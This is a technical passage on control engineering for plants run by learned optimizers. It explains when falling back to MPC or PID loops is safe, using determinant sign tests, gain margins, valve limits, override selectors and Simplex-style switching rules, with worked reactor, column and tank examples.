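where G(s) is the plant's response at rate s and G(0) is the steady-state gain matrix. For very large positive s, this determinant is positive. At s = 0, it equals det G(0) × det K. If that product is negative, the determinant must cross zero at some positive s in between, and the loop contains a growing exponential. Weakening the controller multiplies det K by a positive number, which leaves the sign as it was.

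A controller that is stable on its own model must pass this test on that model, so det K has the same sign as the determinant of the model's steady-state gain matrix. It follows that if the plant is open-loop stable and the controller has integral action on every output, the loop is unstable whenever the steady-state determinants of plant and model have opposite signs. This result applies to linear MPC while no limits are active, because bias correction gives it integral action. Grosdidier (1986) develops conditions of this type from steady-state gains alone in *Interaction Measures for Systems Under Decentralized Control*.

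Ordinary plant tests are too imprecise to determine the sign if engineers measure the four gains separately. With independent standard errors of 1% in each gain, the standard error in the ratio of the two products is 2%, and the margin is 2.9%. The model would then have the wrong sign about 7% of the time, or 39% with standard errors of 5%.

A better test moves both inputs together. Raising reflux and boilup by equal amounts changes the top purity by 0.878 − 0.864 = 0.014 per unit and the bottom impurity by 1.082 − 1.096 = −0.014. The determinant is also

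0.878 × (−0.014) − 1.082 × 0.014 = −0.0274

Both terms are negative as long as the joint move makes both products purer, so engineers need only confirm those two directions. The joint move's effect is about 60 times weaker than that of reflux alone, so the test needs larger moves or more time. Forbes and colleagues mention that at least one vendor's software lets users set bounds on gain ratios during the fit, which can also keep an impossible sign out of the model.

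Even when the model's determinant is correct, the column is sensitive to errors in the flows. Skogestad and Morari simulated a reflux change 20% larger than the controller's signal and a boilup change 20% smaller. With these errors and the steady-state gains above, a planned rise of 0.001 in top purity would become a rise of 0.0148, and the bottom impurity, which should not change, would rise by 0.0173. Skogestad, Morari and Doyle (1988) explain that tight control of such a plant requires large inputs in the direction where the gain is low, and that a small error in the direction of these inputs can greatly amplify their effect. In Skogestad and Morari's analysis, a controller that inverted the column model remained stable for all input errors within the assumed range at the first operating point, but not at the second.

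### The sign in the unstable reactor

For a single loop, Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005), in the textbook that includes *Control Structure Design*, state the theorem in a simpler form, that a controller with integral action becomes unstable if the steady-state gain changes sign. An MPC with a model gain of +1.8 still moves the coolant the right way at 350 K, where the true gain is −3.25.

The proof assumes a plant that is stable without control. At 350 K, the uncontrolled reactor has a mode that grows at 2.83 per minute, and the determinant jumps from negative to positive at that rate without passing through zero. The condition therefore reverses, and the controller needs the opposite sign to the steady-state gain. A hotter steady state ultimately needs colder coolant, but the reactor reaches it only if the coolant is warmer at first.

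The base-case MPC fails at 350 K because it is too weak and too slow. A PI controller can stabilize this reactor only if it changes the coolant temperature by at least 1.14 K for each degree of error. An MPC tuned to correct each error with one lasting move would change it by only 1/1.8 = 0.56 K per degree. It would usually act once a minute, and in that time a half-degree error grows to more than 8 K. An aggressively tuned MPC that acts every few seconds might hold the reactor, but its performance at the base case would not be evidence that it could.

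Correcting the model's gain to −3.25 makes control worse. A step-response model always settles, so the MPC would treat the reactor as stable and warm it when it is already too hot.

Distillation columns can have this problem too. *Multiple Steady States and Instability in Distillation* (Jacobsen and Skogestad, 1995) discusses columns that have several steady states, some of them unstable, even when the mixture has only two components and behaves ideally.

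### Changed limits and misdirected targets

An optimizer that saves energy tends to leave valves near their limits, so the MPC may then have fewer working inputs than it had in the plant tests. Forbes and colleagues describe a paper machine where two steam pressures control the moisture of the paper at two places. When the second steam pressure reaches its limit, an MPC lets the first moisture drift off its setpoint to bring the second moisture closer to its own. That is the correct compromise, but an operator accustomed to separate loops may think the controller has overreacted.

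In the low-pressure column from earlier sections, the MPC sets the pressure setpoint, but its model doesn't include the limit of the cooling water valve that the PID loop moves. The model has a gain of 1 from setpoint to pressure because the PID loop made the pressure follow the setpoint in the tests. Once the valve is fully open, the true gain is zero. If the pressure is 0.1 bar too high, the MPC lowers the setpoint by 0.1 bar and the pressure doesn't change. Bias correction adds the missing change to the predictions, so the MPC lowers the setpoint again, and this repeats until the setpoint reaches its limit. When the evening cools and the valve can control the pressure again, the PID loop pulls the pressure far below the intended value. Engineers can prevent this by giving the MPC the valve position as a measurement with its own limit.

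The steady-state target calculation can turn a modest gain error into a large move because its solution is the lowest-cost corner of the permitted region. Suppose the column has 0.001 of top purity to spare. The model with the wrong determinant predicts a saving from cutting reflux by 0.0399 and boilup by 0.0394. On the plant with g11 = 0.850, this cut raises the purity by 0.00012, which increases the spare purity. The target calculation then cuts both flows further, and in this linear example it stops only at a valve limit.

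Bias correction doesn't protect against smaller errors of this kind either. Shead, Muske and Rossiter point out in *Adaptive steady-state target optimization using iterative modified gradient-based methods* that if a setpoint is out of reach, integral action does not ensure that the reachable target is the one closest to the true optimum. An operator who takes over from a learned optimizer may well leave such a setpoint behind. Until someone has checked the gains, it is safer to turn off the economic part of the target calculation and let the MPC hold the present values.

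### How well plants maintain their models

Model mismatch is common even in plants without a learned optimizer. Forbes and colleagues cite a survey in Japan in which 33% of MPC users called the response to deteriorating performance a major problem. They list changes in feed, ageing instruments and equipment, and new operating strategies among the causes. The engineers who commissioned an MPC are often unavailable to maintain it later.

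Saudi Aramco, where two of the paper's authors work, has more than 100 MPCs at 20 facilities and a company-wide programme to monitor them. Engineers check daily or weekly whether the controllers are running and whether variables are at their limits, but they typically review model quality monthly or quarterly. A learned optimizer can move a plant within hours, so the plant could run at a new operating point for weeks before anyone checked how well the MPC model fits there.

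Operators may also refuse to use the MPC. Forbes and colleagues warn that an operator who does not understand the controller's moves may switch it off and leave it off for the rest of the shift. Saudi Aramco facilities where operators take basic MPC training use their controllers clearly more. Operators who have watched a learned optimizer for a year will have had little practice with the MPC, and after a step-down they are likely to see its least familiar behaviour.

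### Several models and gain schedules

The usual remedy is to store several linear models and switch between them. Forbes and colleagues describe this approach, called gain scheduling, as common and effective. Engineers divide the operating range into regions according to one or two key measurements, then identify a model and tune the controller for each region. This works well for paper machines because each grade of paper has a known weight, so engineers can group grades of similar weight and use one model per group. Each additional region needs its own plant test and upkeep, and engineers must switch between controllers carefully.

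The schedule also needs data from the region where the optimizer runs. For the reactor, engineers could step the coolant at 325 and 330 K, but at 350 K they would first need a feedback loop to stabilize the temperature. The test would then measure the combined response of the reactor and that loop.

Transforming a measurement can sometimes remove the need for several models. Skogestad and Morari used the logarithms of the impurities, so that a drop from 1% to 0.5% counts as much as a drop from 10% to 5%. In these units, the initial response of top purity to reflux changes only from 0.45 to 0.65 per minute between their two operating points, compared with a 14-fold change in raw units. One linear controller designed at the first point gave acceptable control at both, although the column responded more slowly to some changes at the second. In a simulated transition between them, the purities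 followed their setpoints closely. The transformation takes almost no effort, but it helps only with nonlinearity of this form.

### Reinforcement learning that chooses the model

Soesanto also trained a policy that every hour selects setpoint changes and a weight for each of the three ore-grade models. The MPC predicts with the weighted average of the models. The reward includes bitumen recovery, control quality and a penalty for each model's prediction errors, scaled by that model's weight. In simulation, the policy reduced bitumen losses under random disturbances by about 190 barrels a day compared with fixed setpoints and the high-grade model.

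The policy's weights were sensible but not always obvious. On poor ore, it gave full weight to the average-grade model, which predicted slurry density much better than the low-grade model did. On rich ore, it split the weight equally between the average-grade and high-grade models.

This arrangement helps little when the policy fails, because the last weights stay in use, as with any learned MPC tuner. Suppose the policy stops while the vessel is processing poor ore, leaving all the weight on the average-grade model, and rich ore arrives two hours later. By Soesanto's figures, the interface error would be 760, compared with 325 with the right model, and the dilution water would move about twice as much. The setpoints would also still be the ones the policy chose for the poor ore.

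The policy's choices indicated that the right model depends on slurry density as well as ore grade, and Soesanto identifies density as an additional scheduling variable. Engineers could build both variables into an ordinary gain schedule inside the MPC, and that schedule would keep working after the policy stopped.

Soesanto also tested stepping down to MPC, as a safeguard during training. A learned controller explores within alarm limits, and an existing MPC intervenes to keep the vessel inside them. This design assumes that the best operating points lie within the normal range. The assumption suits a controller that tracks familiar setpoints, but it may not hold for an optimizer that has found a better point outside that range.

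### Nonlinear, robust and adaptive MPC

A nonlinear MPC predicts with equations that hold over a wider range. With the full balances, it could plan for the reactor at both 325 and 350 K. But it would need an estimate of the concentration, which plants often do not measure, and would have to solve a harder problem within seconds. Forbes and colleagues name the lack of accurate nonlinear models as the main obstacle to wider use. The model also has to stay accurate as the plant ages. This was the weakness of nonlinear MPC in Bloor and colleagues' simulation of a decaying catalyst.

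Engineers can also fit a neural network to operating data, but it depends on its data just as a linear model does. Another option is to use the optimizer's training simulator in the fallback MPC, since it already covers the new operating point. If the simulator is wrong there, however, the MPC will have the same error that caused the optimizer's poor decisions, and stepping down will remove very little risk.

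Robust MPC plans for a set of possible models. Suppose the reactor's gain could lie anywhere between 1.8 and 3.4. A controller designed for 3.4 is safer but slower, removing only about half of each error per settled move at 325 K. No robust design with integral action on both outputs of a stable plant can handle an uncertain determinant sign, because det K would have to be positive for one model and negative for another. Giving up control of one output avoids the problem. Forbes and colleagues note that commercial software now estimates each model's uncertainty, but the controllers do not use those estimates. An engineer can only make the MPC more cautious or discard the doubtful model.

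Adaptive re-identification repeats the plant test while the MPC runs. At a Saudi Aramco refinery, a test on a catalytic reformer moved seven inputs at once and took about four days, much less time than the original test, which ran without feedback. Software can estimate new models automatically, but it sometimes gets the delays wrong, and engineers still need to review important changes before they load a model into a running controller. Forbes and colleagues see little need for fast automatic adaptation because most chemical processes change slowly. That argument is weaker with a learned optimizer, which can change the operating point faster than these tests can update the model.

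A four-day test is far too long to run after the optimizer has stopped, but engineers can identify the MPC model while the optimizer is still running by adding small steps to its inputs at the operating points where it spends most of its time. The test loses some of the optimizer's savings for a few days, and engineers need to repeat it if the optimizer settles at a new operating point.

### When to use MPC and when to skip it

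MPC is a sound first step down if the PID loops below it keep the plant stable at the current operating point and the valves have travel left. The plant's response should be less than about twice the model's, both early and at steady state. The determinant of the gain matrix should have the same sign in plant and model for every set of outputs that the MPC may have to control together, with a margin larger than the error of the plant test. A fallback model identified where the plant responds most strongly stays within the twofold limit more easily than one identified at average conditions.

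If only the determinant is in doubt, operators can keep the MPC on but stop controlling one of the two outputs. The column's top purity alone has a gain of 0.878, and an error of a few percent in that gain does no harm. This is easier with several small MPCs than with one large one, because operators can switch off the doubtful part and leave the rest running. Forbes and colleagues recommend considering smaller MPCs when engineers first design the controller.

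Operators should skip MPC if the plant is unstable and the MPC moves the valves itself, as in the reactor at 350 K. They should also skip it if an essential valve is at its limit and the MPC doesn't receive that measurement, or if nobody has compared the model with the plant near the current operating point. In those cases, the MPC can drive the plant away from an operating point that PID loops might have held.

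If a fast PID loop held the reactor's temperature and the MPC only set that loop's setpoint, integral action in the loop would make the steady-state gain from setpoint to temperature 1 at both 325 and 350 K. A slow linear MPC could then use the same gain at both points, provided the PID loop, with its base-case tuning, can stabilize the reactor at 350 K.

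## PID loops at operating points they were not tuned for

An engineer tunes a PID loop using a model of the plant at one operating point, even if that model is only a process gain, a time constant and a dead time read off a chart. When an optimizer moves the plant, these values change while the controller gains stay fixed. How far the plant can move before the loop fails depends on the margin the tuning left.

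### Tuning from a model with dead time

To get the three numbers, the engineer puts the loop in manual, steps the valve and records the measurement. The delay before the measurement responds is the dead time θ. The measurement then moves towards a new value with time constant τ1, also called the lag, and the size of the change gives the steady-state gain k. Control Guru, a tutorial website, advises doing this test at the plant's normal operating level, because all three numbers can change with the level.

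A widely used set of rules, called SIMC, converts the numbers into settings for a PI controller. Skogestad and Grimholt (2012), in *The SIMC Method for Smooth PID Controller Tuning*, give them as

Kc = τ1 / [k (τc + θ)]

τI = the smaller of τ1 and 4(τc + θ)

The engineer chooses only τc, the time constant that the controlled loop should have. A smaller value gives faster control but less gentle valve movements. The tightest setting Skogestad and Grimholt recommend is τc = θ.

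The gain margin of that setting follows from a short calculation. If τI equals τ1, the integral action cancels the lag, and what remains around the loop is

L(s) = e^(−θs) / (2θs)

One trip around this loop multiplies the amplitude of a sine wave of frequency ω by 1/(2θω) and delays the wave by a quarter of a cycle plus the dead time. At ω = π/(2θ) the total delay is half a cycle, so the controller's correction adds to the error. The amplitude is multiplied by 1/π at that frequency, so the plant's gain can grow by a factor of π, about 3.14, before the oscillation sustains itself.

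When the lag is longer than eight dead times, the SIMC rule shortens the integral time to 8θ so that the loop recovers faster from disturbances. The gain margin can then fall to 2.96, still well above the usual minimum of 1.7. A more sophisticated rule would add little. Grimholt and Skogestad (2018), in *Optimal PI and PID Control of First-Order Plus Delay Processes*, computed the best possible PI settings for a given robustness and found SIMC close to them, except where dead time dominates. *Closed-Form PI and PID Tuning of All-Pole Plants up to Third Order* (2026) still uses SIMC as its point of comparison.

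### A heated tank at low flow

Suppose a heater warms a stirred tank of 6,000 L, and a thermometer sits downstream in the outlet pipe, with 100 L of liquid between it and the tank. Wolfram's *Dynamics of a Heated Tank with Proportional Integral Differential (PID) Control* simulates a similar arrangement. With flow q, tank volume V, pipe volume Vp and heater power Q, the heat balance is

V ρcp dT/dt = q ρcp (Tin − T) + Q

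which gives k = 1/(qρcp), τ1 = V/q and θ = Vp/q. All three vary inversely with flow. At the design flow of 100 L/min, the lag is 60 minutes and the dead time is one minute.

An optimizer now cuts the flow to 40 L/min to save pumping energy. The gain rises 2.5-fold, the lag to 150 minutes and the dead time to 2.5 minutes. The changes in gain and lag nearly cancel, because the initial slope of the response is k/τ1 = 1/(Vρcp), which does not contain the flow. The longer dead time has nothing to offset it. With a lag this long, the margin is close to

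3.14 × (flow / design flow)

or 1.26 at 40% of design flow. The loop is still stable, but after a disturbance the temperature oscillates with a period of about 11 minutes, and each swing is half as large as the one before.

That figure is for an integral time equal to the lag. The table gives the margins for other common PI tunings of the same tank, in the limit where the lag is much longer than the dead time. The first row uses the Ziegler–Nichols rule from the 1940s, which sets the gain to 45% of the value at which the loop oscillates steadily.

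| Tuning | Margin at design flow | Margin at 40% flow | Unstable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler–Nichols PI | 1.9 | Unstable | 64% of design flow |
| SIMC, τc = θ, integral time 8θ | 2.96 | 1.05 | 39% |
| τc = θ, integral time equal to the lag | 3.14 | 1.26 | 32% |
| SIMC, τc = 3θ, integral time 16θ | 6.1 | 2.3 | 19% |

The problem would disappear if the thermometer were in the tank, because the dead time would then come mainly from mixing, which depends on the stirrer, and the margin would barely change with flow. *First Principle Process Relationships* (2025), an appendix to a book on controller tuning, makes this point for well-mixed vessels in general. But pipes and static mixers have hardly any lag to offset the rising process gain, so the controller gain should normally be proportional to flow. Engineers can therefore identify many of the vulnerable loops from a plant drawing.

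### The reactor's minimum gain

The heated tank fails when the loop is too strong for the new conditions. The reactor from the earlier sections can fail because the loop is too weak. Let a proportional controller set the coolant temperature,

Tc = Tc,s + Kc (Ts − T)

where Ts is the setpoint and Tc,s the coolant temperature that holds it. The controller subtracts 2.092 Kc from the lower right entry of the reactor's matrix of rates. A two-by-two system is stable when the sum of its diagonal entries is negative and its determinant is positive.

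| | 325 K (base case) | 350 K (optimizer's choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the diagonal | −2.03 − 2.09 Kc | 2.38 − 2.09 Kc |
| Determinant | 1.33 + 2.40 Kc | −1.29 + 4.18 Kc |
| Stable for | Every positive gain | Kc above 1.14 |

A gain of 0.5 is a reasonable choice at the base case, where it makes small deviations die away at 1.54 per minute instead of 1.01, with gentle coolant movements. At 350 K, the same gain leaves eigenvalues of 0.67 ± 0.60i, so the temperature swings away from the setpoint and the deviation doubles about every minute. Without control, it would double every 15 seconds. In the full balances, a reactor that starts at 350 K with 0.52 mol/L of A, which is 0.02 mol/L too much, passes 400 K in a little over a minute, by which time the coolant is at its lower limit.

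The determinant is positive for any gain above 0.31, which means that 350 K is then the only steady state of the controlled reactor. That steady state is unstable at gains between 0.31 and 1.14, which a check of steady states alone would miss.

Integral action raises the minimum. With an integral time of one minute, the loop needs a gain of about 1.5.

### Dead time and coolant limits

A gain that is too high also fails to keep the reactor stable. *Basic and Advanced Regulatory Control*, a textbook, calls the range between the lower and upper gain limits the permissible window, and warns that a window that was wide in a pilot reactor may be narrower in a production unit. Without dead time or other delays, the linear model has no upper gain limit. With a dead time of 6 seconds between the controller's signal and the coolant's effect, the proportional gain at 350 K must lie between about 1.5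 and 5.9. If the dead time exceeds about 9 seconds, no proportional gain can stabilize the reactor.

Lag in the cooling jacket narrows the range of workable gains. *Differential dynamic programming with stagewise equality and inequality constraints* (2024) models a reactor of this type with a 20 L jacket and a coolant flow of 150 L/min, which adds a lag of about 3.3 seconds. Together with 6 seconds of dead time, this leaves practically no workable gain. Derivative action widens the range but amplifies measurement noise. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Exothermic Tank Reactor* adds it to a PI controller for greater stability.

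With 6 seconds of dead time and a jacket fast enough to ignore, a gain of 3 would be about twice the lowest stable gain at 350 K and about half the highest. It would also be stable at 325 K, where the upper limit is about 7.8. One fixed tuning could therefore have worked at both temperatures if the engineer had known about the second one.

Coolant limits also cap how much a higher gain can help. At a gain of 3, the coolant reaches its 15 K limit when the reactor is only 5 K from its setpoint, so raising the gain has no effect at larger errors. The limits also determine where the reactor settles. Franco-de los Reyes and Álvarez, in *Anti-windup scheme for PI temperature control of an open-loop unstable chemical reactor*, simulated a similar reactor with three steady states under a PI controller. The reactor settled at a cold, unproductive steady state far from its setpoint with one pair of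 coolant limits, but reached the setpoint with the same gains and slightly wider limits.

They explain that the coolant temperature limits must extend past the two turning points of the curve that relates steady reactor temperature to coolant temperature. In this example, these are at coolant temperatures of about 298.1 and 303.2 K, so limits of 285 and 315 K are wide enough. If the coolant could not get warmer than 302 K, a reactor that had cooled too far could settle near 329 K, 21 K below its 350 K setpoint. The controller would then hold the coolant at 302 K indefinitely, even though holding the reactor at setpoint takes coolant at only 300 K.

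### Valves near their limits

A loop's gain includes the slope of the valve, the extra flow per unit of travel, which depends on how far open the valve is. For example, a valve might have an opening area proportional to travel and take a tenth of the line's total pressure drop when fully open. At 20% open, one more percent of travel adds 2.0% of full flow. At 90% open, it adds 0.13%, because the rest of the line now limits the flow.

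An optimizer that runs a cooling valve at 90% open has therefore cut the loop's gain to a fifteenth of its value at 20%. This makes the loop sluggish and, if its lag is long, also makes it oscillate slowly after every disturbance. For loops with a long lag, SIMC sets the integral time to give a damping ratio of 1, which just avoids slow oscillations, and a 15-fold drop in gain reduces that ratio to about 0.26. A flow controller between the temperature controller and the valve helps only in part. If the flow loop had a time constant of 10 seconds at 20% open, it would have one of about 150 seconds at 90%, slower than a surrounding temperature loop with a time constant of 100 seconds.

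Some valves have the opposite problem, and their gain rises with flow. The gain of an equal-percentage valve is proportional to its flow if the pressure drop across it stays constant. Moving from 25% to 90% of full flow then raises the gain 3.6-fold, which exceeds a gain margin of 3.14. In a heat exchanger, where the process gain falls as flow rises, the valve's rising gain compensates for the change.

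While a valve is fully open and an error remains, the integral term keeps growing, which engineers call windup. Suppose the pressure controller on the low-pressure column has a gain of 100% of valve travel per bar and an integral time of five minutes. If the pressure stays 0.1 bar too high for two hours on a warm afternoon, the integral term accumulates

100 × 0.1 × 120/5 = 240% of valve travel

When the air cools, the valve stays wide open until an opposite error removes this excess. At 0.1 bar below setpoint, that takes roughly another two hours.

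The standard protection against integral windup, back-calculation, adds a term (1/ta) ∫ (us − u) dt to the controller's output, where u is the calculated signal, us is that signal clipped to the valve's limits, and ta sets how fast the correction acts. This keeps the integral term near the limit, so the valve starts to close soon after the pressure falls below its setpoint, but back-calculation cannot supply more cooling in the afternoon.

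### Pairings that change with the operating point

With several PID loops, engineers must decide which valve controls which measurement. One rule in *Standard Advanced control elements*, lecture slides based on Skogestad's review, is to pair a valve that may saturate with a measurement that can be left uncontrolled. Designers apply this rule to the valves that saturate near the base case, but the optimizer may have opened a different valve to its limit.

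Engineers also choose pairings with the relative gain, calculated for a distillation column in the previous section. It equals the gain from a valve to a measurement with all other loops off, divided by the same gain when the other loops hold their measurements exactly. A value near 1 means the other loops barely change the gain.

A blending tank shows how the best pairing can change. Streams F1 and F2 mix to give a total flow F and a fraction x of the first stream. For the pairing of total flow with F1, the gains give a relative gain of

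1 / (1 + (1 − x)/x) = x

At a base case of x = 0.8, this pairing is good. If the optimizer finds a cheaper recipe at x = 0.3, the relative gain is 0.3, and F2 should control the total flow instead. Keeping the old pairing is also riskier. If the other loop is fast, it multiplies the flow loop's gain by 1/0.3 = 3.3, which exceeds the gain margin of 3.14 that the engineer set when tuning the flow loop alone.

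In that column, where the relative gain is 35, the effect of reflux on top purity drops from 0.878 to 0.025 when another loop holds the bottom purity. If only the 0.878 gain changes, falling to 0.850 as in the earlier example, the relative gain becomes about −290, and switching on the bottom loop reverses the effect of reflux on top purity. Operators who switch on the top loop first could see it work well, then lose control when they switch on the bottom loop.

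A relative gain near 1 does not prove that a loop will work, either. Bloor and colleagues chose the pairings for their reactor from relative gains of 0.9997. Coolant temperature has no effect on the reactor's volume, so the relative gain of the concentration loop stays near 1 right up to the concentration's peak, where the loop's process gain changes sign.

### Limits that only the upper layers enforced

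A linear MPC or an optimizer may have kept the plant within limits on variables that no PID loop measures. In a distillation column, too much vapour holds liquid up on the trays, which is called flooding, and a rising pressure drop across the column is an early sign of it. If the MPC kept that pressure drop below a limit and operators step down to PID, the temperature loop can raise the steam flow until the pressure drop exceeds the limit.

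Override control puts some of this protection into the regulatory layer. A second PI controller, with the pressure-drop limit as its setpoint, calculates its own signal for the steam valve, and a selector sends the smaller of the two signals to the valve. If the temperature controller calculates 64% and the pressure-drop controller 58%, the valve goes to 58%. Until the pressure drop recovers, the column is not held at its temperature setpoint. The unselected controller needs the same windup protection as a controller with a saturated valve.

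A limit that requires less steam needs a minimum selector, and a limit that requires more steam needs a maximum selector. If two limits on one valve require opposite moves, no selector can satisfy both, and the plant needs another valve or a different operating point.

Plants already use such logic widely. *Systematic Design of Active Constraint Switching Using Classical Advanced Control Structures* (Reyes-Luá and Skogestad, 2020) reports that most process plants build their supervisory layer from PID-based structures. *Systematic Design of Active Constraint Switching Using Selectors* (Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad) notes that selector blocks come with any standard DCS, but engineers have designed them by intuition and experience. Experience is a poor guide at an operating point that nobody has run. The optimizer may push the plant to a limit that was always far away at the base case, and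 that limit will have no selector unless someone lists the optimizer's active limits and adds one.

### Schedules, adaptive tuning and looser gains

Gain scheduling suits plants like the heated tank, where one measurement, the flow, accounts for the change in process behavior. Making the controller gain proportional to flow and the integral time inversely proportional to it restores the original margin at every flow. Standard industrial controllers can do this, and Siemens' *Gain Scheduling* (2009) gives a worked example for one of them.

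The choice of scheduling variable matters. *First Principle Process Relationships* mentions a failed attempt to schedule a reactor's temperature controller on liquid level. More liquid heats and cools more slowly, but it also covers more of the jacket, and the two effects cancel.

Engineers can get the data for a schedule while keeping the loop in automatic, using a test that Skogestad and Grimholt describe. The engineer switches off the integral action, sets the gain to about half the value that would cause steady oscillation, and steps the setpoint. The engineer can then calculate k, τ1 and θ from the size and time of the first peak and the size of the following dip. In their example, the test gave a dead time of 1.67 and a lag of 3.0, compared with 1.47 and 2.5 from a detailed model. For an unstable reactor, Franco-de los Reyes and Álvarez used a relay test, in which the controller switches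 the coolant between two values and the engineer fits an unstable model to the resulting oscillation.

Adaptive tuning repeats such estimates automatically. It works for slow changes such as fouling, but it needs variation in the data, and a loop that has been steady for a week provides little. At a step-down it also has to adapt quickly. The reactor with a gain of 0.5 would pass 400 K before an adaptive tuner had data from one full swing, which takes about ten minutes. A learned tuner already trained at the new operating point avoids this delay, but it may be part of the system that the operators are switching off.

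Looser tuning needs no extra equipment. Choosing τc = 3θ for the heated tank halves the controller gain, doubles the integral time and raises the margin at 40% flow from 1.05 to 2.3. The price is slower recovery. The accumulated error after a lasting disturbance is proportional to τI/Kc, so it becomes four times as large. Skogestad and Grimholt also give a lower limit for the gain,

Kc,min = Δu0 / Δymax

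where Δu0 is the input change that cancels the largest expected disturbance and Δymax the largest acceptable deviation. An operating point close to a constraint allows a smaller deviation and so demands a higher gain. And on the unstable reactor, a cautious engineer who halves a gain of 2 to 1 loses the reactor.

### The case that PID is robust enough

Most PID loops will probably keep working at the operating points an optimizer chooses, as many engineers would expect after a century of running them through changes in feed, weather and throughput. *First Principle Process Relationships* estimates that over 90% of processes settle by themselves after a change and that fewer than 1% run away. A PID loop with a gain margin of 3 tolerates a threefold error in gain, while a simple linear MPC without a penalty on its moves tolerates only a twofold error.

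That argument assumes well-tuned loops, but Skogestad and Grimholt write that a plant visit will usually show "a large number of the PID controllers are poorly tuned". *Implement an Effective Loop Tuning Strategy* (2013), in the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' magazine CEP, attributes part of this to Ziegler–Nichols settings, whose oscillations have led many engineers to tune by feel, one loop at a time. It adds that this makes the whole process less able to recover from disturbances. These are practitioners' judgements without counts of loops, so they don't show what share would fail at a new operating point.

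A poorly tuned loop can still have a large margin. A sluggish loop, for example, may tolerate a change of operating point better than a tight one, as in the heated tank. But the margin of a loop tuned by feel is unknown until someone measures it, and Dogru notes that tuning the loops of a complex plant can take a long time.

*First Principle Process Relationships* observes that many of the continuous processes with the greatest direct economic benefits respond so slowly that they behave almost like integrators. The heated tank is of this type. The average loop is also a poor guide because an optimizer has most reason to change the operating points of these slow loops.

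## Deciding when to step down, and to which layer

The optimizer keeps moving the plant while it runs, so a lower layer that could take over now may be unable to ten seconds later. Operators therefore need a rule that removes the optimizer while some other layer can still recover the plant. The best-developed rule comes from the Simplex architecture, part of a broader family of methods called run-time assurance. Lui Sha and colleagues designed Simplex for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems, as Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds on Simplex because complete verification of realistic learned systems remains out of reach.

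### Testing one more step

A Simplex system has an advanced controller, a baseline controller and a decision module. The advanced controller, here the learned optimizer, performs well, but nobody has verified it. The baseline controller is simple, and engineers have shown in which states it can take over and keep the plant safe. The decision module chooses which controller's output goes to the valves.

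In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017) call a state admissible if it violates no safety condition, and recoverable if the baseline controller would keep every later state admissible after taking over from it. A vehicle that has not yet hit an obstacle but can no longer brake in time is in an admissible but unrecoverable state.

Let x be the present state, a the action that the optimizer proposes, f(x, a) the predicted state one decision interval later, and R the set of recoverable states. The optimizer may stay in control only if

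f(x, a) ∈ R

When the optimizer's action fails this test, the forward switching condition is met and the baseline takes over. If the plant starts in R, it stays there, because an optimizer action that passes the test leads to another state in R, and the baseline, by the definition of R, keeps the plant in R from any state in it. This argument doesn't depend on any property of the optimizer, so it also holds for a badly trained one.

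Phan and colleagues list three ways to run the test. The decision module can shrink R by the largest change possible in one interval and switch when the state leaves the smaller set. It can also simulate the proposed action or compute every state the plant might reach.

The reactor from earlier sections illustrates the loss from this shrinking. Here R is the certified set V ≤ 47 around 350 K, which reaches up to 356.7 K at half conversion. The worst action on the hot side is to use the warmest coolant, 315 K, which heats the reactor by about 1 K per second near the edge of R, according to the full balances.

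| Decision interval | Highest temperature, at half conversion, from which any action is still safe for one interval |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 355.7 K |
| 5 seconds | 352.6 K |
| 10 seconds | None; the reactor leaves the set even from 350 K |

With a ten-second interval, a decision module that assumes the worst action would never let the optimizer run, but one that simulates the proposed action would easily approve a coolant temperature of 301 K at 350 K. The module can also run faster than the optimizer. If the optimizer writes new values every five minutes, the module can repeat the test on them every second.

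Dead time increases how far ahead the test must predict. If coolant changes take six seconds to act, the optimizer's coolant settings keep affecting the reactor for six seconds after the switch, so even a test that runs every second must predict about seven seconds ahead.

In Abdi and colleagues' design, the baseline controller runs first in every cycle and writes its command to the valve. The advanced controller, here the optimizer, runs next, and the decision module replaces the baseline's command only if the test succeeds. If the optimizer crashes, the baseline's command therefore stays in place.

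### What happened in experiments

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a rule for switching to a fallback controller on a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. The fallback was a simple path-following controller, and they had certified in advance the states from which it could recover. They reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 simulated runs. A test that looked one 0.05-second interval ahead kept every run within the limit, but the simulation used the same equations as the certificate.

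The same test failed on the physical robot. The table totals the results for three curved tracks and all the fallbacks tested, with 5 to 10 random faults for each combination.

| Look-ahead | Switches to a fallback | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

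The certified equations leave out wheel slip and motor delays, so the predicted state was wrong. A longer look-ahead compensated for the error by switching earlier. A process plant has the same problem when its heat transfer or valve response has changed since the model was fitted. The proof still holds for the model, but the look-ahead has to be set from tests on the plant.

Jäger and colleagues then used a neural network, trained to imitate a person, to drive the robot. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the fallback took over about once per run over three runs, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. They report no runs of the network alone, so the number of violations the fallback prevented is unknown.

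Phan and colleagues report larger counts, from simulation. A rover with a learned controller had to reach a target among obstacles. The decision module switched to the baseline in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the baseline then had control for about 16 seconds on average. Without the Simplex system, the same learned controller proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 of 1,000 test runs. Retraining it while the baseline was in control reduced that to 8. In an artificial pancreas, where the only safe action is to turn off the insulin pump, a deliberately undertrained controller caused a switch in 250 of the first 400 runs and, after retraining, in none of the remaining 9,600.

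In the closest process example, MPC is the advanced controller. Mhaskar, El-Farra and Christofides (2005), in *Robust Stabilization of Nonlinear Processes Using Hybrid Predictive Control*, simulated a heat-producing reactor at an unstable operating point, with a feed temperature that varied by 8% and a heat of reaction 50% off its assumed value. The fallback was a controller with a calculated stability region. In one run, the state neared the edge of that region after 0.6 seconds, and the supervisor switched to the fallback. In another, the MPC had no feasible solution at the start, so the fallback ran until one appeared 0.465 minutes later.

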